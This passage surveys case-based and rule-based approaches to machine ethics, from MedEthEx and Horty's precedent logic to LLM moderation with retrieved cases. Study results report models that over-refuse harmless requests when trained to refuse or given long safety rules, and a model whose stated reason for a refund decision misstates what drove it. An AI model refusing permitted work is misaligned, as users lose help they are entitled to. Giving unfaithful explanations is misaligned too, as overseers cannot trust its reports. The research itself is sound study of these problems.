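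The program couldn't derive a duty to help an injured person from a general duty to help, because a general duty doesn't imply a duty to perform every specific kind of help. It learned from the reversed data that one should not help an injured person. A prohibition on harm does cover every specific way of harming someone, so the program can apply it to kicking or stabbing.

The perfect score on prohibitions also required a good deal of preparation. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a thesis, reports the same results with two further axioms, against lying and breaking agreements. It describes adding 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's general knowledge, including a rule that classifies banishing people because of a disability as discrimination. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson chose the label that fitted the axioms.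 The experiment shows that axioms can protect a program from bad training when its knowledge connects an action to one of them, but not how often that connection would exist for actions that nobody had prepared for.

The order of a person's statements may also matter, because she can change her mind. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) addresses this. If Karli lets a program tell her children about her health and later tells it not to share her medical records, the later, broader prohibition cancels the permission. If she lets it share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower prohibition is an exception to the permission, whichever statement came first.

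The researchers built these rules into SocialBot, a chat program that shares people's preferences only when it can infer that they would allow it. It answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. In one, Plato forbids sharing his tastes in drinks with Socrates, then permits sharing his taste in juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. This is the cautious choice, but Plato may have meant juice as an exception. Since the researchers supplied the correct answers, the perfect score mainly shows that SocialBot applies their rules as intended. Olson and colleagues also note that the dialogues covered only one kind of action.

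### Guarini's neural network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify moral cases. The cases describe someone killing another person or allowing them to die, along with motives and consequences. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which receives a description one element at a time and retains a trace of the earlier elements. He gave the network no rules, and after training it contained no written rules or stored cases.

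Each case produces a pattern of activity inside the network, which can be treated as a point in a space. Cases that the network handles alike tend to lie close together, so a killing in self-defence might end up far from a killing for money, even though the descriptions share most of their words. SAGE achieves something comparable, but anyone can read the facts and probabilities in its generalisations, whereas a reader needs further analysis to interpret the numbers inside the network.

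Guarini used the network to examine particularism, especially Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that neural networks show how people could classify situations without moral principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) raises doubts about this suggestion. Two cases can be more or less alike in several respects, which people who argue by analogy try to state. They do so using contributory standards, such as the standard that killing someone counts against an action but doesn't settle whether it is wrong. A network that was never given such standards may still have organised its cases in a way that reflects them.

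Even so, the network cannot use these standards as reasons. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) says that on its own it can't represent reasons explicitly or give them to others. He suggests that a separate process could use the network's similarity space for case-based reasoning. The network would then do roughly what content vectors do in MAC/FAC, supplying cases for a slower process to compare. Guarini thinks this kind of similarity could help keep judgments about related cases consistent, but that checking a whole system of moral judgments for coherence would take too much computation.

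## How explicit principles and precedent constraints are drawn from cases

SAGE and Guarini's neural network both evaluate a new dilemma by its similarity to earlier ones. Researchers have also developed stricter methods that use judged cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that learns a written principle from cases and then applies it without consulting the cases again. Horty (2025) keeps the cases but replaces the judgment of similarity with a logical test of whether a past decision binds a new one.

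### Duties as numbers

Computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with JEREMY, a program named after Jeremy Bentham that adds up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause. They abandoned this approach because maximising pleasure can require violating someone's rights. They turned to W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind a person unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. The next program, MedEthEx, learns to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

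MedEthEx deals with a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, improve the patient's quality of life, and respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest possible satisfaction.

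In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The scores are as follows:

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Improve quality of life | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The right action, according to Anderson and colleagues, is to accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The program represents the case by its three differences, always subtracting the worse action from the better one. It learned from this case and three others:

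| Refused treatment | Better action | Harm | Quality of life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because the patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

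No weighted sum of the duties with positive weights fits these verdicts. If h, q and a are the weights of harm, quality of life and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4q. The chemotherapy case requires h + q > a, so 4h + 4q > 4a. Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. The program therefore needs a more flexible way to express how the duties interact.

### Inductive logic programming

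MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning if-then rules from examples of what the rules should and should not cover. The four cases in the table are the positive examples, and reversing their signs gives four negative ones. For instance, the antibiotic case becomes (4, 4, −3), which represents the false claim that trying again is better than accepting.

The program looks for a set of clauses, each setting a minimum for every difference. Every positive example must satisfy at least one clause, and no negative example may satisfy any. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how a later program searches for these clauses. It starts with minimums so low that every example satisfies them, then raises them until no negative example does. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

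Leaving out minimums that exclude nothing, MedEthEx learned that an action is better than the alternative if at least one of these holds:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, quality of life ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- quality of life ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Under this principle, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would cause either any harm or a severe loss in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. When a new patient refuses treatment, the program checks the scores against these minimums, regardless of how closely the patient's story resembles any of the four cases.

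The dilemma has 18 possible versions, because there are three levels of harm, three of lost quality of life and two of autonomy. According to Anderson and colleagues, the principle learned from four of them also covers the other 14.

Most of those 14 cases require very little learning. The antibiotic case combines the greatest harm with the greatest loss in quality of life. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal is right even there, it is right in the other eight cases with fully autonomous decisions. Four more follow by similar reasoning from the other training cases.

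In the remaining two cases, the decision is not fully autonomous, and refusing would cause harm but no loss in quality of life. No training case isolates harm in this way. The program recommends trying again because nothing in its training rules that out. A different principle fits the four training cases equally well. It would rate harm and lost quality of life from 0 to 2 each and, for decisions that aren't fully autonomous, recommend trying again if the ratings total at least 2. Under this principle, the worker should accept a refusal if its only bad effect would be mild harm.

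Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But the alternative principle, which also fits the training cases, gives both duties the same weight, so the cases don't favour Ross's view. The preference for preventing harm came from how the program extrapolated, although the researchers agreed with the result.

### GenEth and missing features

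GenEth extends the method to any type of dilemma with two possible actions. It starts without a list of duties, and an ethicist supplies the relevant features along with the cases. In the main example, an automated system must decide whether to take control of a car from its driver.

Suppose an ethicist enters two cases in which a driver is speeding and the system would override her by taking control. The ethicist says the system should take control in one case but not the other. If the two cases have identical scores, GenEth detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to say what differs. One driver might be taking a passenger to hospital, for example. The ethicist can then add a feature for preventing imminent harm, which removes the contradiction. GenEth can therefore reveal that an encoder left out an important reason, but only when the omission produces conflicting verdicts. Truth-Teller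 had no comparable way to do this.

GenEth learned a five-clause principle from six driving cases. An action is better under one clause if it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever its other effects, and better under another if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the system could steer the car back. Steering back is better under the lane clause, but leaving the driver in control is better under the harm clause. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, so at best it yields a tie.

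The principle is still consistent with all six training cases, since none of them contains this conflict. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything such a system would do, and expect more cases to refine the principle. GenEth can suggest types of case to add, but an ethicist still has to supply the verdict for each.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists answer multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, responding to refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took part, including one who belonged to the project.

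| Ethicists | Answers | Matched GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| Project member | 28 | 28 (100%) |
| Four others | 112 | 95 (85%) |
| All five | 140 | 123 (88%) |

All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed on each of the other 11. Disagreement was highest on refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

About 60% of the questions came from GenEth's training cases. A match on those questions shows that other ethicists share the verdicts GenEth started with. This matters because the method depends on consensus, but it doesn't test whether the learned principle works on new cases. Only about 11 questions tested that, and random guessing between two actions would produce a match about half the time.

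Anderson and Anderson thought that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would learn from the wording which features the program uses, and choosing the relevant features is a large part of the moral problem.

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) also describes a prototype that ran on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and reminded patients to take their medication. An overseer told the robot when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much good the dose would do. The robot adjusted its duty scores as time passed and used a learned principle to choose its next action.

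Anderson and Anderson thought case-based reasoning would not have produced the general account of ethical relevance they wanted, but they still used the original cases to justify decisions. Someone who questions a decision can trace it to a clause in the principle, and trace that clause to the cases behind it. In their 2015 paper, they call this justifying the action by analogy. By then the principle has already determined the decision, so the analogy only helps to explain it.

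### When a precedent binds

MedEthEx learned that the worker should try again with the chemotherapy patient, but not whether the reason was the harm, the lost quality of life or both. If the ethicists had specified that harm alone was a sufficient reason, the program's answer for patients who face only harm would not have been a guess. Horty's account of precedent includes the reason for the decision as part of each case.

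The account comes from research on how earlier court decisions constrain later ones. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), traces it to a theory by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond and to the way HYPO and its descendant CATO represent cases. A factor is a feature of a case that counts for or against a decision. A precedent consists of:

- X, the set of factors present in the case
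- s, the side that won
- U, the reason for the decision, a set of factors in X that favour s

A new case with factors Y must go to the same side if it meets two conditions:

1. Every factor in U is also in Y.
2. Every factor in Y that favours the other side is also in X.

In the engineering board's Case 89-7, for example, an engineer learned of dangerous defects in an apartment building. In a simplified version, the danger to people and the building code violations are factors that favour disclosure. The engineer's agreement to keep the information confidential and the fact that the defects are outside his field favour silence. Suppose the board decides for disclosure and gives the danger as its reason.

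| Case | Factors for disclosure | Factors for silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Danger, code violation | Confidentiality, outside his field | Disclose, because of the danger |
| New case 1 | Danger | Confidentiality | Must disclose |
| New case 2 | Danger | Confidentiality, lawsuit | Open |

In new case 1, an engineer has agreed to confidentiality and discovers a danger, but the defects don't violate any code. The board's reason is present and no new factor favors silence, so the precedent binds. The missing code violation makes no difference because it wasn't part of the reason. If the board had relied on both the danger and the violation, the new case could be decided either way.

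The constraint follows from a ranking of reasons. By choosing disclosure because of the danger, the board ranked danger above confidentiality and the problem of expertise, both separately and together. Someone who chose silence in the first new case would have to rank confidentiality above danger, which would contradict the precedent.

The second new case adds a lawsuit in which the engineer is an expert witness. The precedent involved no lawsuit, so it doesn't establish that danger outweighs confidentiality and a lawsuit together. A later board could choose silence for those two reasons without contradicting the precedent, but not for confidentiality alone, even in this case, because the precedent ranked danger above confidentiality.

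The board's real Case 90-5 also involved a lawsuit, and the board still found the engineer's silence unethical. In this simplified version, Case 89-7 didn't require that conclusion. The board made a new choice, which would bind later cases with the same factors. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, another paper on Horty's account, describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons this way, one case at a time.

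The ranking can also be stated as a set of rules with exceptions. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* uses this restatement to reconcile the account with the traditional view that precedents establish rules. In the example, the rule would be that engineers must disclose a danger unless a strong enough reason overrides that duty, and each later case would help show which reasons are strong enough.

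### How this differs from similarity

In an analogy, one extra difference usually makes a match slightly worse, and a program like MoralDM may still accept it. On Horty's account, a single new opposing factor frees a later case from a precedent, however many other factors the two cases share. A precedent can also bind a case that looks quite different from it. For example, a danger in a chemical plant and one in an apartment building count as the same factor if both are labeled "danger".

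This precision depends on the list of factors. If the list included the client's embarrassment as a factor for silence, Case 89-7 would no longer require an engineer with an embarrassed client to disclose the danger, though the engineer still could. If the list is too short, precedents bind too often because it omits important differences between cases.

The simple version of the account has a similar problem with degrees. It treats a factor as either present or absent, so a slight danger counts the same as an imminent collapse. Case 89-7 could then require an engineer to report a defect that will probably never hurt anyone. HYPO's dimensions avoided this problem because they recorded degrees. Canavotto cites several later versions of the account that also allow factors to have different values.

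### Consistent and inconsistent libraries

If the factors are fixed and the case library is consistent, every decision that respects the constraint keeps the library consistent. The constraint guarantees only consistency, not morally good decisions, because consistently bad precedents are as binding as good ones.

Real libraries often contain conflicts. Suppose one board ranks danger above confidentiality, and another, in a case with the same two factors, ranks confidentiality above danger. Under the original definition, a new decision is permissible only if the resulting library is consistent, so no decision would be permissible once the library contained a conflict.

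Canavotto studies a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a new decision must not add any inconsistency to those already in the library. She proves that at least one decision is then permissible, whatever the library contains. In a new case, a decision-maker is therefore either required to decide for one side or free to decide for either, and never faces contradictory obligations.

In the example, a later board could choose either disclosure or silence in a case where danger and confidentiality are the only factors. Despite the conflict, the library can still guide decisions on other questions. But one bad precedent can cancel a good one, and the logic can't identify which of the two is bad.

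Canavotto also shows that a program could check the requirement efficiently. Checking it directly means considering every pair of opposing reasons, and ten factors on each side produce 2²⁰ pairs, or just over a million. Her method instead compares the proposed decision with the stored cases, which takes at most 150 comparisons for a library with 50 decisions on each side.

### A robot childminder

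Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit have proposed using precedents to give machines norms. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a research seminar, includes Canavotto's summary of the idea and mentions a robot childminder as a possible application.

An invented example shows why this might suit a household. A father lets his daughter play outside in the dark because a neighbour is watching her. On another dark evening the neighbour is watching again, but the mother says no because it is raining. The two decisions are consistent, since rain is a new factor. The robot must now let the girl out on a dark, dry evening when the neighbour is watching, but keep her in if it is also raining. It has combined the parents' decisions into a single ranking without either of them having to write a rule.

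If the girl has a cough on a dry evening, the father's decision no longer settles the matter. A designer could have the robot ask a parent whenever its precedents leave a question open. A program that relied on similarity would need another way to decide when to ask, such as a similarity threshold. But the robot would recognise that the cough matters only if someone had put illness on its list of factors.

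A related project combines this kind of legal reasoning with logic and language processing. The Viennese research funder WWTF says the project aims to convert large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis lead the project, and part of their plan is to derive complex norms from simple decisions. Like the childminder, this is a research plan rather than a tested system.

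### Reasons for a reinforcement learning agent

Horty also developed a more general logic of reasons, in which defeasible rules lead from facts to obligations and some rules take priority over others. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed combining this logic with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Dargasz built and tested a version in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

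The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, or the agent may push them in by colliding with them. Anyone in the water soon drowns unless the agent rescues them. An agent rewarded only for deliveries would have no reason to help.

The agent learns its obligations from a moral judge who comments on particular situations. If it continues its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent then adds a rule that a person in the water creates an obligation to rescue them. It can likewise learn that a person on the bridge creates an obligation not to push them off. If it can't fulfil both obligations, the judge can tell it which one takes priority.

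The design separates working out these obligations from carrying them out. To prevent collisions, a component can use a method called shielding to block any move that would push someone off the bridge. Rescuing someone requires a sequence of moves, so the agent trains separately for that task. In new situations, the agent determines its obligations from the rules and priorities it has learned, rather than searching for the most similar situation that the judge has commented on.

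Dargasz tested the agent in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and a larger one. The agent learned its obligations from the judge's feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with a rival method that gives an agent separate numerical rewards for moral and practical goals. Dargasz considered the results promising, although the experiments exposed limitations in the design and implementation.

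The judge in these tests was another program with fixed rules, so the results show that the agent could recover and follow rules that somebody had already written. Dargasz suggests that a group of people affected by the system could act as the judge. They would probably disagree at times, as the people who set precedents do, and a test with a single rule-based judge can't show how well the agent would handle such disagreement.

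One of Dargasz's examples shows how much depends on the priorities. An agent that has learned to put rescuing people above not pushing them may push someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning, and Dargasz considers this arguably sound reasoning. But the person it pushes may also drown, so whether the agent should do this surely depends on its chances of saving both, which a ranking of the two obligations doesn't include. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework, and proposes that future versions use expected outcomes to help set the priorities.

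## How language models use cases described in ordinary language

The programs described so far needed people to turn cases into facts, factors or scores, or at least to help a translator do so. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it receives, can take both the source cases and the target case in ordinary prose. An engineer could paste in the story of Case 90-5, and the model might cite Case 89-7 and recommend reporting the danger.

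The engineer might then believe that the system has found a similar case, that its answer depends on that case, and that the similarity it mentions is the actual reason for the answer. Each belief needs separate evidence. A model could receive a good precedent without it affecting the answer, or it could copy the precedent's verdict and then mention a similarity that made no difference.

### Retrieval by embedding

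To find similar cases, the system first uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Training adjusts the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose Case 90-5 is represented by the invented three-number vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), Case 89-7 by (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a case about misleading advertising by (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The cosine with Case 90-5 is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for Case 89-7 and 0.36 for the advertising case. The system retrieves the cases with the highest values and gives their text to the language model, together with the new case.

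SIROCCO's first stage also compared lists of numbers, but each number counted a kind of fact that a person had coded. The numbers in an embedding have no such labels, but they let the system match "keep this between us" with a demand for confidentiality, although the two share no words. Because an embedding reflects topic and phrasing as well as structure, comparing embeddings would probably lead to the same trouble that MAC/FAC had with the two restaurant bomb scenarios, and the language model would have to identify the difference that matters.

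Some coding remains. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a content moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, which they tested on posts that may stir up hostility between men and women. Before the system embeds a post, a model called NoteCap turns it into a structured record of its risky phrases, main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. In a test on 2,000 posts, the system correctly identified 69% of the safe posts and 65% of the unsafe ones when it embedded the raw content, and 88% and 85% when it embedded NoteCap's records. NoteCap learned from 100,000 annotated posts, so the work of coding is done when preparing the training data rather than for each new case.

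Lu and colleagues also tried general-purpose models in place of NoteCap and ran each one five times on the same posts. With GPT-6.1-sol, the most stable of them, the five most similar cases changed between runs for about 12% of safe posts and 8% of unsafe ones. Someone who asks the same question twice may therefore get different precedents.

### The 2023 case repository

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build the library of judged cases that a retrieval system needs. Each case is a question that someone might ask an AI system, paired with a judgment about what kind of reply is appropriate. They tried the process on requests for legal advice.

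The process begins with a small set of seed cases. Feng and colleagues collected 33, many from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States says the company sells user data and shows advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

Experts then identify the dimensions that affect which reply is appropriate. Feng and colleagues held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered five types of reply: a warning about the content policy, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data. HYPO's dimensions similarly recorded which changes in the facts would help each side.

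Next, a language model varies the seed cases along these dimensions. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the game company's question and asked for three versions that differed in what the advertisers do. In the first version the advertisers collect no data, in the second they collect it independently, and in the third they share it with the company.

GPT-4 also narrowed the question, which it was not supposed to do. The original question is about legal strategy in general, but all three versions are specifically about privacy, advertising rules and user consent. If people judged one of these versions differently from the original, the narrower question could be the cause.

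Finally, members of the public each see a case with five possible replies. They rate every reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. They can also correct generated cases that make no sense.

Feng and colleagues had carried out only part of this plan when they published it:

| Step | Done | Proposed |
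|---|---|---|
| Seed cases | 33 legal questions | Cases from other fields |
| Dimensions | Six workshops with 20 legal experts | Workshops with other professions and non-Western legal experts |
| Variations | Examples written by GPT-4 | A full repository, extended as new questions arrive |
| Judgments | Design of the rating task | Ratings from the public |
| Use | None | Guiding an AI system's replies |

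Their paper reports no public ratings, so the cases in the repository were not yet precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, explains that the approach is appealing because people may agree about particular cases even when they can't agree on principles. The public ratings would test whether people do agree about cases. If half the raters wanted the game company to get specific advice and the other half wanted a refusal, the repository would record a disagreement that no precedent could settle.

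### Precedents compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang, two members of the same team, tested in *Case Law Grounding* (2023) whether past decisions guide judgments better than rules do. Their system retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one. GPT-4 (gpt-4-turbo-preview) then reads each past case separately, along with its decision, and marks it as relevant or not. The system adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases, and if there is a tie, it follows the most similar case on either side. For comparison, the same model made its own decision from a list of written rules.

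One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and the correct answer was whatever the moderators had actually done. The other was to predict how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang also had people do both tasks, with either cases or rules to help them. These are the gains in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points:

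| Task and group | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderation, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation, r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation, r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but the cases came from the same moderators and raters whose judgments defined the correct answers, so they contained information missing from the rules. In the toxicity task, both groups had the same rules, so the rules couldn't show how the groups differed. Some of the human results also rest on very little data, since participants judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus.

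The voting rule also affected accuracy. After choosing the relevant precedents, the human participants also made their own decisions, which didn't have to follow the vote. In the four groups where voting was more accurate than the rules, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they have behaved badly, the free decisions were more accurate than the rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions by the model because the retrieved cases wouldn't all fit in its prompt. Models now accept much longer prompts, so this limit no longer applies.

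Chen and Zhang had no condition without guidance. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, included one in a study of how models respond to dangerous requests. They tested three open models with no special instructions, with a long list of safety rules, and with a short, general rule accompanied by example cases. The scores below measure how much useful detail the models gave in reply to harmful requests, so lower is safer:

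| Model | No guidance | Long rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The prompt with cases worked best with every model, but the two Llama models were already so safe on these requests that they had little room to improve. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues suspect that detailed rules draw a model's attention to alarming words. However, the prompt with cases also had much shorter rules, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adding cases from that of shortening the rules.

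A model can also easily get a low harm score by refusing everything. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Deepthought-8B to refuse outright, both scored 0.00 but turned down many harmless requests. Training on reasoning about cases gave both models a score of 0.32 and reduced their helpfulness less. Training on reasoning about the long rules gave 0.87 for Llama and 2.12 for Deepthought.

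Lu and colleagues compared precedents with rules, using a newer model and far more data. Twenty expert moderators had sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk. Given only the written policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B found on average about 50% of the posts at each level. CaseLaw, which labels each post by a vote among up to 16 retrieved precedents, found about 84%. The policy then changed, and a fifth of the posts got new labels. After Lu and colleagues updated the labels in the library, CaseLaw still found 83%, while the best rival system fell from 79% to 66%. Precedents evidently make a system easy to update, provided someone relabels the affected cases.

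In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, with precedents added to rules rather than replacing them. Both models read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. They had to identify which rule, if any, a Reddit comment or a sentence had broken. Retrieved precedents could help simply by shortening the list of likely rules, so Mazzoni and Failla kept the full list available in the main comparison. Jev still generally chose the right rule more often with precedents. For Laya, precedents often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

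These experiments all used prepared collections of posts or requests, so they don't show how the methods would perform in daily use. The systems also didn't have to resolve moral dilemmas like those MoralDM handled. An earlier system, *MOKA* (2023), retrieved labelled moral scenarios, but it used them to identify morally significant events in a text rather than to judge what someone should do.

### How retrieved cases change an answer

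Retrieved cases affect the answer by design when they vote on it, but when a language model reads them and then decides for itself, someone has to test whether they make any difference. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits, varying the facts of the past cases separately from the decisions recorded for them.

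In one example, a customer of the online game store Steam wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update has removed the cooperative mode that the store advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given this request along with three near-copies about the same missing mode but with weaker claims. It approved the refund in none of six attempts when the near-copies were marked "deny", and in all six when Yao and colleagues changed only those three decisions to "approve".

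They repeated the test on 65 requests under nine real policies, choosing requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time. With three past cases, the approval rates were as follows:

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
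| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The models' answers depended on the precedents they received. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average. The increase was about 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests, and about 31 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 on a separate set with fictional policies.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often alongside strong past cases than alongside weak ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna 21 points less often. The models may be responding to what the new request lacks compared with the past cases. For example, a customer who played for three hours looks less deserving next to three customers who played for under two hours. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedents, and it can be reasonable. Alternatively, strong cases may raise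 the standard, as a good essay can make the next one look worse.

To test whether the effect brought decisions closer to the right answer, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests using the written policy. Strong past cases lowered approval by about 25 points on requests these people would approve and by about 23 points on those they would deny, so some decisions moved away from the human answer. Under Horty's constraint, by contrast, a precedent either binds a new case or leaves it open, and never counts against a similar decision.

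The recorded decisions also had more influence when the past cases were more similar to the request and when the request was a close call. Changing the decisions in near-copies of the request moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points, compared with 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. With these less similar precedents, the effect was only 4 points on requests that were mostly not close calls. Precedents therefore have the most influence where the model's decision is least certain, so a wrongly decided precedent can do the most damage there.

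In a smaller test, letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55 points to 38. Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and replace the stored decision with its own. With a quarter of the stored decisions wrong, this reduced the unwanted shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the planned 70%. A second, unplanned analysis suggested that the check removed most of the influence of the wrong decisions. But the checking model also made mistakes, which then served as precedents.

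### When surface details change

A model can rely on a precedent but match it to the new case using the wrong features. To check for this, one kind of test changes the surface details of a case but keeps its structure, so the answer should stay the same. Another changes a few important words, so the answer should change.

Early models often failed tests of structural analogy. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Yuan and colleagues introduced SCAR, a test of matching relations between two systems, in 2023 and found that models including GPT-4 often struggled with it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that on ARN, a 2024 test that used stories, models did well when the analogous story also looked similar but had difficulty when it did not. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which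 even o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, was inconsistent on three questions that required the same steps.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones that produced these results. Research has also moved from scoring models to studying what happens inside them. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that models can represent an abstract relation between things as well as the things themselves. For example, missing a train but meeting a dear friend has little in common on the surface with getting injured but coming back stronger, but in both cases some good comes from a misfortune. A model that can represent such a relation has part of what structure mapping requires, though it may not use the relation when a more obvious similarity suggests a different match.

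The clearest test with moral content is in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which first confirmed that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios resembled people's, then changed a few words in the scenarios to alter their meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two as about equally moral. The models' training data may have included the original scenarios or similar ones, which would explain why the models' ratings of those scenarios resembled people's.

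The four models in that test were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, all old by 2026 standards. The refund experiment suggests that newer models do respond to fairly small differences between cases. Each past case was a copy of the request with one to five details changed, and replacing the weak cases with the strong ones lowered the average approval rates of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna by more than 20 points. It does not show whether these models would also give the right weight to a small moral difference. A researcher could test this by showing them the bomb thrown onto the patio as a precedent and then asking about the guest thrown onto the bomb.

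Such a test would need to control for changes in ethical stance. A model that counts lives in one scenario and appeals to rights in the next might be applying each theory correctly. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the ethical stance in the prompt the same while making minimal changes to the scenario. Any unexplained change in the verdict is then harder to attribute to a change in stance.

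### Stated analogies and actual reasons

When DeepSeek approved the Steam refund, one explanation it gave was that the missing cooperative mode was a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases". This was partly accurate, because the past cases did change the decision. But the model refused the refund when past cases with the same complaint were marked "deny", so the shared complaint can't have been the whole reason for the approval.

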